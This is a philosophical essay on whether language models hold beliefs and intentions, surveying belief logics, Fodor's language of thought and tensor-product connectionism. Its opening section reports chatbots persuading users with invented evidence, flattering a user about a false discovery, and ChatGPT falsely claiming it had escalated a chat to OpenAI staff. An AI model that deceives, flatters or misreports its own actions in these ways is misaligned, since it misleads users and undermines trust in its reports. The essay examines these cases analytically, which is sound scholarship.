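# Whether large language models have beliefs and intentions, and what representation would suffice

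## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People describe chatbots as they describe one another, saying that one "thinks the shop closes at six", "wants to help" or "tried to talk me out of it". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. They disagree partly about the machines and partly about what belief and intention are, a subject on which philosophers had rival theories long before language models existed. The answer also has practical uses, since people invoke beliefs and intentions to define harmful behaviours that depend on intent, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

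In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a chatbot. One participant named the theory that the government spreads chemtrails (chemicals supposedly released behind aircraft) to control behaviour, and rated their confidence in it at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with its usual safeguards, to argue for the theory. Its replies endorsed the theory and offered invented evidence, which failed a fact-check. By the end, the participant rated their confidence at 99 and was calling for people to stand up to those in power. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, lowered the rating to 10.

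This participant moved much further than most; the average rise in the same condition was about 12 points. In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in most conversations, whatever its instructions.

We might naturally say that the chatbot in the chemtrails conversation persuaded the participant, lied, and argued sophistically. Each description requires something different of the system. Persuasion in a thin sense requires only an effect on the participant, which the two ratings establish. Persuasion in a thick sense also requires an intention to produce that effect, and here the intention most obviously belongs to the research team, who wrote the instruction. Lying seems to require a speaker who believes the statement is false. Sophistry also requires an aim, because it means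 offering an argument that seems good but isn't, in order to win assent rather than establish truth.

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims in its case for the conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, according to a fact-checking model with web access. Something in GPT-4o must have been sensitive to the difference between true and false claims, or the instruction could not have worked so well. That sensitivity falls short of belief, since a smoke detector is sensitive to the difference between smoke and clean air without believing anything. Participants' belief in the conspiracies still rose by about 4.6 points on average, partly because sophistry does not need false premises and can mislead by selecting and arranging true statements.

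Nobody had asked ChatGPT to deceive Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose story *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) tells in detail. Over about three weeks in May 2025, its replies convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new mathematics capable of breaking modern encryption. When he asked whether it was stuck in some role-play, it said no and assured him that the discovery was real. Eleven days later, after he confronted it with objections from Gemini, it conceded that it was all "just words". It also told him that it had escalated the conversation to people at OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, asked OpenAI about this. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had no such ability and was lying to the user.

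ChatGPT may have believed the mathematics at first and then changed its mind. It may have disbelieved the theory all along and flattered the user. Or it may have believed nothing at any stage, and each reply was just a likely continuation of the conversation. The transcript fits all three explanations, and to choose between them we need a clearer idea of what a belief is.

### Belief, credence and intention

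A proposition is what a declarative sentence says, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences that express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and someone else may doubt or fear the same thing. Belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. It need not involve reflection, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Belief sentences, which report beliefs in the form "S believes that P", are opaque, meaning that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false.

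A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One standard way to determine the number is by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open, and so has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. The participant's ratings of 49 and 99 are rough self-reports of credence. High credence may not be enough for belief, though. Some philosophers hold that a person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still not believe that it will, because the person treats the matter as open until the draw.

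An intention is the state of being settled on doing something or bringing something about. It is more than a desire, since people want many things they have no plan to pursue. Functionalists define mental states by their typical causes and effects. On their view, believing that an action would lead to some result and wanting that result will typically cause a person to intend the action, unless they have an overriding contrary desire.

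Belief and intention also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, which is whether the mind should match the world or the world should match the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to divide the attitudes into two groups. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, so someone whose belief doesn't match how things are has made a mistake. Desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit, and an unfulfilled desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Intentions belong with desires. Suppose a forecaster believes that the participant will end the conversation convinced, and a propagandist intends it. If the participant stayed doubtful, the forecaster would have to revise the forecast, while the propagandist would try another argument. This distinction is awkward to apply to language models because a good prediction of what a propagandist would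 write next is itself propaganda.

The remaining distinction is between occurrent and dispositional belief. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. When she turns to something else, she still has it as a dispositional, or standing, belief that can come to mind when relevant. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal yet often act and react as though they thought otherwise. He argues that their occurrent judgment differs from their dispositional belief. This difference matters at least as much for a chatbot. What ChatGPT told Brooks on one evening is a single output, whereas a dispositional belief would have to show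 up across many conversations, including ones with people who hoped for the opposite answer.

### How a language model works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Millière and Buckner (2026) explain for philosophers in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention adds information from "class" to the list for "it". Another step in each layer transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one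 layer is called an activation vector, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers.

At the top of the stack the network converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If s(t) is the score of token t, its probability is

P(t | all the tokens so far) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", the token "be" receives a high probability. The software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of rounds. Throughout the conversation the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, ordinarily stay fixed.

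These are probabilities of tokens, and a token's probability is not by itself a credence in a proposition. Suppose a model is asked whether chemtrails are real and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6. The figure may be high because the prompt asked the model to play a believer. It may also be lowered because some of the probability goes to "Certainly", which would express the same answer.

Training sets the weights in two stages. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts them so that the model better predicts the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, typically by training the model on selected examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its own responses, which favour those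 that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words, before they answer.

Some critics conclude from this description that a language model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or believe. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but that does not mean helping with reproduction is all that brains do. The reply is sound, but it only removes an argument against beliefs in language models, and showing that they have beliefs still requires evidence.

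If a language model has beliefs or intentions, they might be represented in its weights, its activations or the text it writes for its own use. Weights last from one conversation to the next, which makes them the natural candidates for anything like dispositional belief, although no single weight stores a fact and changing one may affect answers on many subjects. Activation vectors arise while the model processes a particular text, so they are better candidates for occurrent states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which use a language model to pursue goals and keep plans and memories in ordinary words, have a language of thought, and that this language is English. If that were right, a reader could find an agent's beliefs by reading its stored text. But the written words may not play the causal role they appear to play. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the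 validity of a model's written reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was correct, and others in which training on nonsensical reasoning improved performance.

### Content, belief and intention as separate questions

Debates about the minds of language models often conflate three questions. The first is whether a model has any states with content, meaning states that are about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The second is whether any of those states is a belief, and the third is whether the model has intentions.

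A state can have content without being a belief. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about grammatical number from models' activations, the models handled agreement worse. So some internal states carry this information and guide the choice of verb. If training has also given such a state the function of tracking number, then the state can be wrong about the number, and it counts as a representation on the account that Millière and Buckner favour. Few people would say that the model also believes the subject is plural. The state has one narrow function, whereas a person who believes something can draw conclusions from it, use it to make plans, and assert it when asked. Theories of belief disagree in large part about how much of this wider role a state must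 fill to count as a belief.

Having beliefs does not entail having intentions. We can conceive of a system that has a rich and accurate picture of the world and uses it to answer questions, but is not trying to bring anything about. Such a system might be wrong about chemtrails and spread the error widely without trying to convince anyone.

Most accounts of belief in this debate leave aside the question of consciousness. Many theorists accept attitudes that never become conscious. One possible example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a speaker's knowledge of the grammar of their own language, which nobody can discover simply by introspection. John Searle, a prominent dissenter, held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. If he was right, any doubt about whether machines can be conscious is also a doubt about whether they can have beliefs.

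There are four competing views about whether language models have beliefs. The first two are forms of representationalism, which holds that to believe something is to have an internal state with the right content and the right role. On the logical view, that state is an attitude to a structured sentence, whose parts combine by rules like symbols in a formula. On the vector view, a network can hold a proposition as a pattern across the numbers in its activation vectors, without storing a sentence anywhere. The behavioural view, or interpretationism, is that a system believes whatever best predicts and makes rational sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's finding that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs" fits this view. The sceptical view, or deflationism, is that talk of a language model's beliefs is false or at best a useful way of speaking. Its supporters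 can cite *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them.

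## The logical view: a belief is an attitude to a structured sentence

The logical view starts from a puzzle about names. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege observed that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" records a discovery in astronomy, although both names refer to the planet Venus. The puzzle is sharper in belief sentences. In the Superman comics, the reporter Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly. She does not believe that her colleague Clark Kent can fly, although he is Superman, so she would scream if she saw Clark fall from a roof.

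First-order logic, the standard logic of names, predicates and the quantifiers "every" and "some", gets this case wrong. Its predicates apply only to objects, so we have to treat what Lois believes as an object and give it a name. Let flying(x) name the proposition that x can fly. Then we can write:

1. Believes(lois, flying(superman))
2. superman = clark
3. Believes(lois, flying(clark))

Line 3 follows from the other two lines by substitution of identicals, the rule that whatever is true of a thing under one name is true of it under any other. The rule works for ordinary predicates, so if Superman weighs 100 kilograms, Clark Kent does too. Here, though, it leads from two truths to a falsehood. Adding the true premise that Lois does not believe that Clark can fly gives a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic.

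Programmers face this problem when they write software that reasons about what people believe. Some theorem provers treat belief as an ordinary predicate because it is fast, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warn that this soon leads to inconsistencies. Their program, ShadowProver, hides the contents of belief sentences from the first-order part of the reasoning by replacing line 1 with a single symbol, P, and line 3 with another, Q. Since P contains no names, the prover can't use the fact that Superman is Clark to swap one name for the other. In a separate step, the program applies special rules for belief to the full formulas.

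Frege's solution was that a name has both a bearer and a sense, which is a way of presenting that bearer. He held that a name inside a belief sentence refers to its sense, and that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses. Other philosophers hold that a name contributes only its bearer. On their view, Lois believes a single proposition, which she accepts when someone states it using one name and rejects when they use the other, and line 3 is strictly true. But both sides need some difference inside Lois to explain why she relies on Superman to catch her and would never rely on Clark.

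The American philosopher W. V. Quine drew a further distinction in 1956. Suppose Ralph believes that someone is a spy. He may believe only that spies exist, as most people do. Or there may be a particular person whom he believes to be a spy, in which case he should call the security services. If B_r means "Ralph believes that", we can write the two readings as follows:

- B_r ∃x Spy(x): Ralph believes that there is at least one spy.
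- ∃x B_r Spy(x): there is someone of whom Ralph believes that he is a spy.

Logicians call the second pattern quantifying in, because a quantifier outside the belief operator controls a variable inside it. In Quine's story, Ralph suspects a man he glimpsed in a brown hat of being a spy, and thinks a man he once saw at the beach is above suspicion. Both are the same man, Ortcutt. It is unclear whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, because the variable x stands for Ortcutt himself, however anyone describes him, while Ralph's opinion depends on the description. So anyone who quantifies into belief needs an account of which ways of thinking about a person suffice for a belief about that person.

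### Belief as truth in every compatible world

Logicians have developed two main families of treatment. Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician, founded one of them in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. He described a person's beliefs by the possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that those beliefs leave open. The central definition is:

B_a φ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world compatible with what a believes at w.

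Suppose Lois believes that Superman is in Metropolis and has no opinion about the weather there. Superman is in Metropolis at every world compatible with her beliefs, and it is raining at some of those worlds and dry at others. Hintikka also used an operator C_a, for "it is compatible with everything a believes that". C_a φ is true when φ holds at at least one compatible world, so it is equivalent to ¬B_a ¬φ.

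This definition blocks the substitution. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name one man at the actual world, but at the worlds compatible with Lois's beliefs they name two men, only one of whom can fly. If she learned who Clark was, those worlds would no longer be compatible with her beliefs, and the definition would allow the substitution. Many philosophers, however, follow Saul Kripke in holding that a name refers to the same individual at every possible world, so for them there is no possible world at which Superman is not Clark. To use this solution, they must allow that some of Lois's "worlds" are not ways things could really have been.

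The order of the quantifier and the belief operator expresses Quine's distinction. B_r ∃x Spy(x) requires every world compatible with Ralph's beliefs to contain a spy, who may be a different person in each. ∃x B_r Spy(x) requires the same person to be a spy in all of them.

The usual axioms are:

- K: B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ)
- D: B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ
- 4: B_a φ → B_a B_a φ
- 5: ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ

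Rule N also makes B_a φ a theorem whenever φ is. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes this system, KD45, as the canonical account of idealised belief. Axiom K lets a believer draw conclusions from conditionals she believes. Axiom D means that she never believes both a proposition and its negation. Axioms 4 and 5 mean that she is always right about what she does and does not believe. The logic of knowledge adds that whatever someone knows is true, but KD45 has no such axiom because beliefs can be false.

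Axioms 4 and 5 are doubtful as claims about people. If Schwitzgebel is right, someone who sincerely says that the races are equal may be mistaken about their own standing belief. Hintikka's explanation of compatibility in effect builds in axiom 4. On his account, if a believes q, anything compatible with her beliefs must be consistent with both q and her believing q. *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) drops the second requirement, which allows a person to believe q without being sure that she does.

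We can give up D, 4 and 5 by changing which worlds count as compatible, but K and N follow from the definition of B_a itself, and together they imply logical omniscience. Suppose a believes φ₁, …, φₙ, which together entail ψ. By the definition, φ₁, …, φₙ are all true at every world compatible with what a believes. Since they entail ψ, ψ is also true at every such world, so a believes ψ.

The proof makes no assumption about how clever a is. It therefore implies that anyone who believes the rules of chess also believes the correct answer to whether White can force a win, a question no human player can answer. Similarly, anyone who knows the standard axioms of arithmetic would know all their theorems, which Parikh (2007) calls absurd in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*. He connects this with a problem in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can learn from deduction if the conclusion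 is already implicit in the premises.

The consequences for persuasion are just as strange, because argument alone could never persuade a hearer. If she believes the premises of a valid argument, then by the proof above she already believes the conclusion. If she does not believe the conclusion, then there is a premise she does not believe either, and the argument gives her no reason to accept that premise. A speaker could still change her mind with new information, but not by showing her what follows from what she already thinks. A sophist would also struggle to mislead her, because misleading arguments depend on hearers who cannot see at once what follows from what.

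We could reply that Hintikka's logic describes what people's beliefs commit them to, whether or not they have noticed. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, calls these commitments implicit beliefs and gives a weaker logic for explicit beliefs, the ones a person actually holds. The distinction is sensible, but persuasion works on explicit beliefs, so a theory of persuasion needs an account of what a hearer has worked out.

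### Stored sentences and limited inference

The rival treatments start from how a person or a computer might store beliefs. In *Computational Models Of Beliefs and The Semantics Of Belief-Sentences*, Moore and Hendrix (1982) interpret belief sentences using computational models of psychology. They argue that the difficulties of possible-world accounts come from confusing the conditions under which a sentence is true with what a competent speaker knows about its meaning. On such an approach, whether "Lois believes that Superman can fly" is true can depend on how Lois's memory encodes the information, even though speakers understand the sentence without knowing anything about the encoding.

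The most explicit version is the deduction model, which Konolige introduced in *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983) and developed in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). It represents an agent's beliefs with a set Δ of formulas in some internal language and a set ρ of inference rules, which may be incomplete. The agent believes φ if and only if φ is in Δ or follows from Δ by the rules in ρ.

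Suppose Mary's Δ contains "Fido is a terrier", "every terrier is a dog" and "Tom is not a dog". Her rules, ρ, let her apply a general statement to a particular case and then use modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", so she believes that Fido is a dog. To conclude that Tom is not a terrier, she would need modus tollens, the step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". If ρ lacks that rule and any equivalent, she does not believe that Tom is not a terrier, although Hintikka's definition would require her to. This restriction is realistic because, as *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024) notes, untrained people do not often draw modus tollens conclusions spontaneously.

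The deduction model also explains how Lois can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark does. Her Δ contains flies(superman) but lacks the true identity superman = clark, so she cannot derive flies(clark). Once she stores the identity, she can make the substitution herself.

If a belief is an attitude to a stored sentence, no two distinct sentences express exactly the same belief. Hadley points out that, on this view, someone can believe that Mary has a brother without believing that she has a male sibling. Yet English and German speakers can share the belief that snow is white, even though they express it in different sentences. Defenders of stored sentences therefore need a separate account of when two sentences have the same content. The possible-worlds view has the opposite problem, since it makes all logically equivalent sentences express one belief.

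Konolige's model also leaves the problem about persuasion partly unsolved. Mary believes everything that her rules can derive, however long the derivation. If her rules allow every step of an argument, she already believes the conclusion and learns nothing from hearing it. If a step needs a rule she lacks, it is unclear why she should accept it. The model needs a limit on effort as well as on rules. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (2017) attaches a number k to the belief operators, which limits how much reasoning goes into a belief. For formulas without quantifiers, a high enough k recovers every logical consequence. Solaki tries to model what an agent can feasibly infer from what she knows, and hopes to use findings from cognitive science to do so. With a limit of this kind, a hearer who believes the premises and can follow each step can still learn something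 when a speaker takes her through the argument.

### Sentences in the head

The deduction model describes beliefs as if the believer stored formulas. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people do store them, in an inner code he called the language of thought. One motive for his view is to explain how beliefs cause behavior. Lois's belief that Superman is nearby makes her look up, but Frege took propositions to be abstract objects outside space and time, and such objects are usually assumed to cause nothing. An inner sentence expressing the proposition would be a physical pattern in her brain, so it could cause her to look up.

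On Fodor's account, to believe that p is to have an inner sentence that means p and plays the role of a belief. Philosophers often picture this as keeping the sentence in a "belief box". A person who wants p to be true has the same sentence in a "desire box". The boxes stand for different ways of using the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hypothetical robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks what elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence.

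The hypothesis explains why people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that Lois loves Clark can also think that Clark loves Lois, as we should expect if both thoughts are arrangements of the same parts. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later used this observation to argue against neural networks as models of the mind.

One objection is that people have too many beliefs to store. Lois surely believes that Superman is shorter than the Eiffel Tower and has fewer than forty fingers, though she has probably never considered either claim. Fodor's defenders can answer that the brain stores a core of sentences and derives the rest as needed. This is Konolige's model again, and it raises the same question of how much effort the derivation can take. Lois may already believe a conclusion she could draw in half a second, but surely not a theorem that would take her ten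 years to derive.

### A calculus of belief and intention

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, have worked with a family of formal systems called cognitive calculi. In one of these, the deontic cognitive event calculus, B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t, and I(a, t, φ) means that a intends φ at t. The calculus has similar operators for knowledge and desire. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use these operators to automate the doctrine of double effect, a moral principle that permits some harmful side effects of an action but forbids harm that the agent intends. Software can apply that principle only if it can distinguish an action's intended effects from its unintended ones.

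The calculus gives its operators their meaning through rules of proof rather than possible worlds. Under one rule, if a perceives φ at one time, a believes φ at any later time. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) describes a rule for communication, by which a hearer who receives φ from a speaker comes to believe that the speaker believes φ. The rule does not make the hearer believe φ herself, but it does assume that she takes every speaker to be sincere.

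Rejecting possible worlds does not by itself remove omniscience, because another rule can bring it back. Under this rule, if an agent a believes some premises and those premises prove φ, then a believes φ at any later time, however soon. *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) concedes that people do not reason like this and suggests that the rule fits organisations and nations better.

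These systems can also handle degrees of belief. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) defines five strengths, from weakest to strongest: acceptable, some presumption in favour, beyond reasonable doubt, evident, and certain. A conclusion takes the strength of its weakest premise, and the reasoner may combine only premises of similar strength. The paper applies this scheme to the lottery paradox, in which someone seems to believe that each ticket will lose and also that one ticket will win. Its solution is that the person holds the conflicting beliefs with different strengths. Under the weakest-premise rule, however, small doubts never add up. The conjunction of a thousand claims, each beyond reasonable doubt, is also beyond reasonable doubt. If the claims were independent and each had a credence of 0.999, the conjunction would have a credence of only about 0.37.

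*Strength Factors* also contains a good example of a nested belief sentence: "John believes now that Mary perceived that it was raining". One way to formalise it is:

∃t < now : B(john, now, P(mary, t, holds(raining, t)))

The innermost part of the formula, holds(raining, t), means that it is raining at time t. P(mary, t, holds(raining, t)) means that Mary perceives at t that it is raining. B(john, now, …) means that John now believes what is inside it. The quantifier ∃t < now means that all this holds for some time t before now.

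The last part matters because the quantifier stands outside the belief operator. The formula means that there is a particular past time, perhaps noon yesterday, of which John believes that Mary perceived rain then. Suppose he knows only that Mary came home wet one day last week. We would then need a different formula:

B(john, now, ∃t < now : P(mary, t, holds(raining, t)))

The English sentence covers both cases. Neither reading implies that it rained, since John may be wrong. The third argument of each operator can be any formula, so the operators can be nested further. The formula I(s, t, B(h, t′, φ)) means that s intends at t that h should believe φ at t′, which is the intention that persuasion in the thick sense requires.

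Clark and Bringsjord use this approach to argue that language models cannot be sophists. They contrast these models with the lying machine, a program Clark built in 2010 that constructs misleading arguments. It stores its beliefs about the world separately from its beliefs about what its audience believes. They say a program can represent "Daniel believes that all zeepers are meepers" only by turning the sentence into an explicit formula. A language model turns it into vectors of numbers, which in their view irreversibly destroys its propositional content.

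They consider the objections that a "belief box" may be unreasonable to require, since it is unclear that humans have one, and that sentences in a chatbot's prompt might serve as well. In reply, they ask us to imagine hearing that all zeepers are meepers and that Ellie is a zeeper. When someone later asks whether Ellie is a meeper, we can answer and explain why, because the content was in our minds before the question.

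The reply shows that people can retain content and reason from it later, but not that they retain it as a formula. The objection to numbers is also wrong as it stands, because a digital computer stores the lying machine's formulas as numbers too. They count as formulas because of how the program uses them, for example by finding "zeeper" in two different sentences and connecting them. The logical view is therefore better understood as a set of requirements for how a system uses its states than as a ban on numbers.

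### What belief needs and what reporting it needs

One requirement is that the attitude be distinct from the content, as B and I are distinct from φ. Belief itself requires this, because a system that represented a claim the same way whether it accepted, doubted or imagined it would have content without belief.

The logical view also requires separable constituents, such as a symbol for Clark that recurs in every formula about him. Belief requires at least the effect of such symbols, which is to connect Lois's pieces of information about "Clark" with one another and keep them separate from her information about "Superman". If she hears that Clark has broken his leg, she should stop expecting him to walk to work but still expect Superman to fly. Recurring symbols would explain how she does this, but her behaviour does not rule out other explanations.

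Similarly, belief requires some inference, but not all of logic. If someone accepted that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs, but was never inclined to treat Fido as a dog, we would have reason to doubt that they believed both things. Yet people have beliefs despite their trouble with modus tollens. Inference by form, which applies rules to sentences because of their shape, explains how we can reason about zeepers without knowing what they are. That ability matters greatly for argument, but a creature that could reason only about familiar things might still have beliefs about them.

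Nesting is different, because a person can believe that it is raining without thinking about what anyone believes. We need nesting to report that belief, and a person needs it to have beliefs about other people's beliefs. A sophist, for example, needs it to anticipate what an audience will accept.

Quantifying into a belief is mainly something the person reporting it does. When we say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, we connect Ralph's state of mind to a man whom we can identify and Ralph perhaps cannot. Ralph needs a state that is about that man and remains about him when the man takes off the brown hat, but he does not need a quantifier that reaches into his own beliefs.

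## The vector view: a network can hold a proposition without storing a sentence

The logical view left us with requirements on how a system uses its states. The system must connect its pieces of information about one person, keep them separate from its information about other people, and draw some conclusions from what it accepts. On the vector view, a neural network can do all this with patterns of numbers that contain no sentence. Philosophers raised two objections to this idea around 1990, and both are still relevant to language models.

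### Systematic thoughts and separate beliefs

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared connectionist models of the mind, which are neural networks, with classical models, which are programs that manipulate symbols. Theorists of both kinds accept that minds contain representations. But Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that only the classical approach is committed to representations with combinatorial structure, in which complex representations have simpler ones as parts and get their meaning from those parts and their arrangement.

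They used this difference to explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that Lois loves Clark can also think that Clark loves Lois. A network could represent these two thoughts with patterns that have nothing in common, and learning to use one would then not help it use the other. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionists lack an adequate theory of how the mind is built if they cannot explain systematicity, and they have no alternative to a language of thought if they explain it by implementing one.

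Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised a different problem in 1990. We normally assume that beliefs are separate. Suppose Ann believes that the shop closes at six and that it is about to rain, and she hurries out of the house. Either belief could have made her hurry, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* identifies this assumption, propositional modularity, as central to their argument. On this assumption, beliefs are functionally discrete states with interpretable contents and causal roles. In a network where every weight contributes to every answer, no part seems to correspond to a single belief. They inferred that if human memory works this way, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. Stich later described the target as "certain sorts" of connectionist model, which leaves open whether shared weights are enough to cause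 the problem.

A network with two weights shows that they are not. Suppose it has to store that Ann has three cats and Bob has one. We code the question about Ann as (1, 1) and the question about Bob as (1, −1). The network multiplies each number in the question by the corresponding weight and adds the results. With the weights (2, 1), it gives the right answers:

- Ann: (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 3
- Bob: (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 1

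Each weight helps store both facts, but we can still change one fact without changing the other. If Ann gets two more cats, changing the weights to (3, 2) raises her total to five and leaves Bob's at one. This works because the two codes are at right angles, so a change along one doesn't affect the other. Two weights have room for only two such codes, and a third would interfere with at least one of them. A language model has far more room but also far more to store, so we should expect its beliefs, if it has any, to be only partly separable.

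### Binding names to roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered the systematicity objection with a device called the tensor product. A network needs something like it because simply adding vectors doesn't record who trusts whom. If Ann is (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) for both "Ann trusts Bob" and "Bob trusts Ann".

Smolensky's solution is to bind each name, or filler, to a role before adding. Let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role, written with the sign ⊗, is a grid of numbers, or matrix, containing every number in the filler multiplied by every number in the role. For "Ann trusts Bob" we get:

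- Ann ⊗ agent: rows (1, 0) and (0, 0)
- Bob ⊗ patient: rows (0, 0) and (0, 1)
- the sum: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)

For "Bob trusts Ann" we get:

- Bob ⊗ agent: rows (0, 0) and (1, 0)
- Ann ⊗ patient: rows (0, 1) and (0, 0)
- the sum: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

The two sums now differ. We can recover who fills a role by multiplying a matrix by that role's vector. With the agent vector, the first matrix gives (1, 0), which is Ann, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Bob. The example leaves out the verb, which would need its own vector and role. A network that binds in this way is systematic, because the same procedure can put Ann in either role. *Systematicity* reports simulations in which two widely used kinds of network generalised from structure less well than human subjects did, and tensor networks overcame this limitation.

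So far each number in the matrix has stood for one name in one role, as in a table of symbols, but the method works just as well with distributed representations. Let Ann = (0.8, 0.6), Bob = (−0.6, 0.8), agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (−0.8, 0.6). The matrix for "Ann trusts Bob" then has the rows (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96). Multiplying it by the agent vector still gives Ann, (0.8, 0.6), although no single number in the matrix stands for her.

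Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that constituents of this kind have no causal role of their own. When a classical machine stores the sentence "Ann trusts Bob", it also stores the word "Ann", which can affect what the machine does next. The tensor machine stores only the sum. We use the matrix for Ann as agent, with rows (0.48, 0.64) and (0.36, 0.48), to calculate the sum, but the machine need not contain that matrix. They argued that a constituent that is absent from the machine cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why thought is systematic.

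Tim van Gelder replied that a complex representation does not have to contain its parts the way a written sentence contains words, as long as there are reliable procedures for building it from them and getting them back. David Chalmers added the example of a network that turned codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones without first unpacking the words. A component may also explain something without being a separate object. A ship sailing north-east has a single velocity, but its northward component explains when it will reach a given latitude. Similarly, a later stage of a network that multiplies by the agent vector will respond differently if Bob takes Ann's place. However, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) surveys the networks offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn and finds it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

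Only one half of the dilemma, though, threatens the claim that language models have beliefs, namely the possibility that networks are not systematic. The other half matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, which was whether connectionists had a rival theory of the human mind. If a trained network turned out to implement a language of thought, connectionists would lose that argument, but the network would have exactly the structured contents that the logical view requires.

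### What trained transformers have learned

Tensor products also become very large. Binding a vector of 1,000 numbers to a role vector of the same length produces a million numbers, and binding the result to another such role produces a billion. Standard transformers have no built-in tensor products, and the activation vector for each token has a fixed length, so any binding they do must be learned in training.

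Researchers first studied transformers' behaviour by training them on artificial languages and testing them on new combinations. The models did almost perfectly when a familiar word appeared in a new position, such as a subject noun used as an object. Millière and Buckner report that a 2022 study found the models failed almost completely when the sentence structure was new, as when phrases were nested more deeply than in training. Later work traced much of this failure to accidental features of the tests, and the models did significantly better once researchers removed those features.

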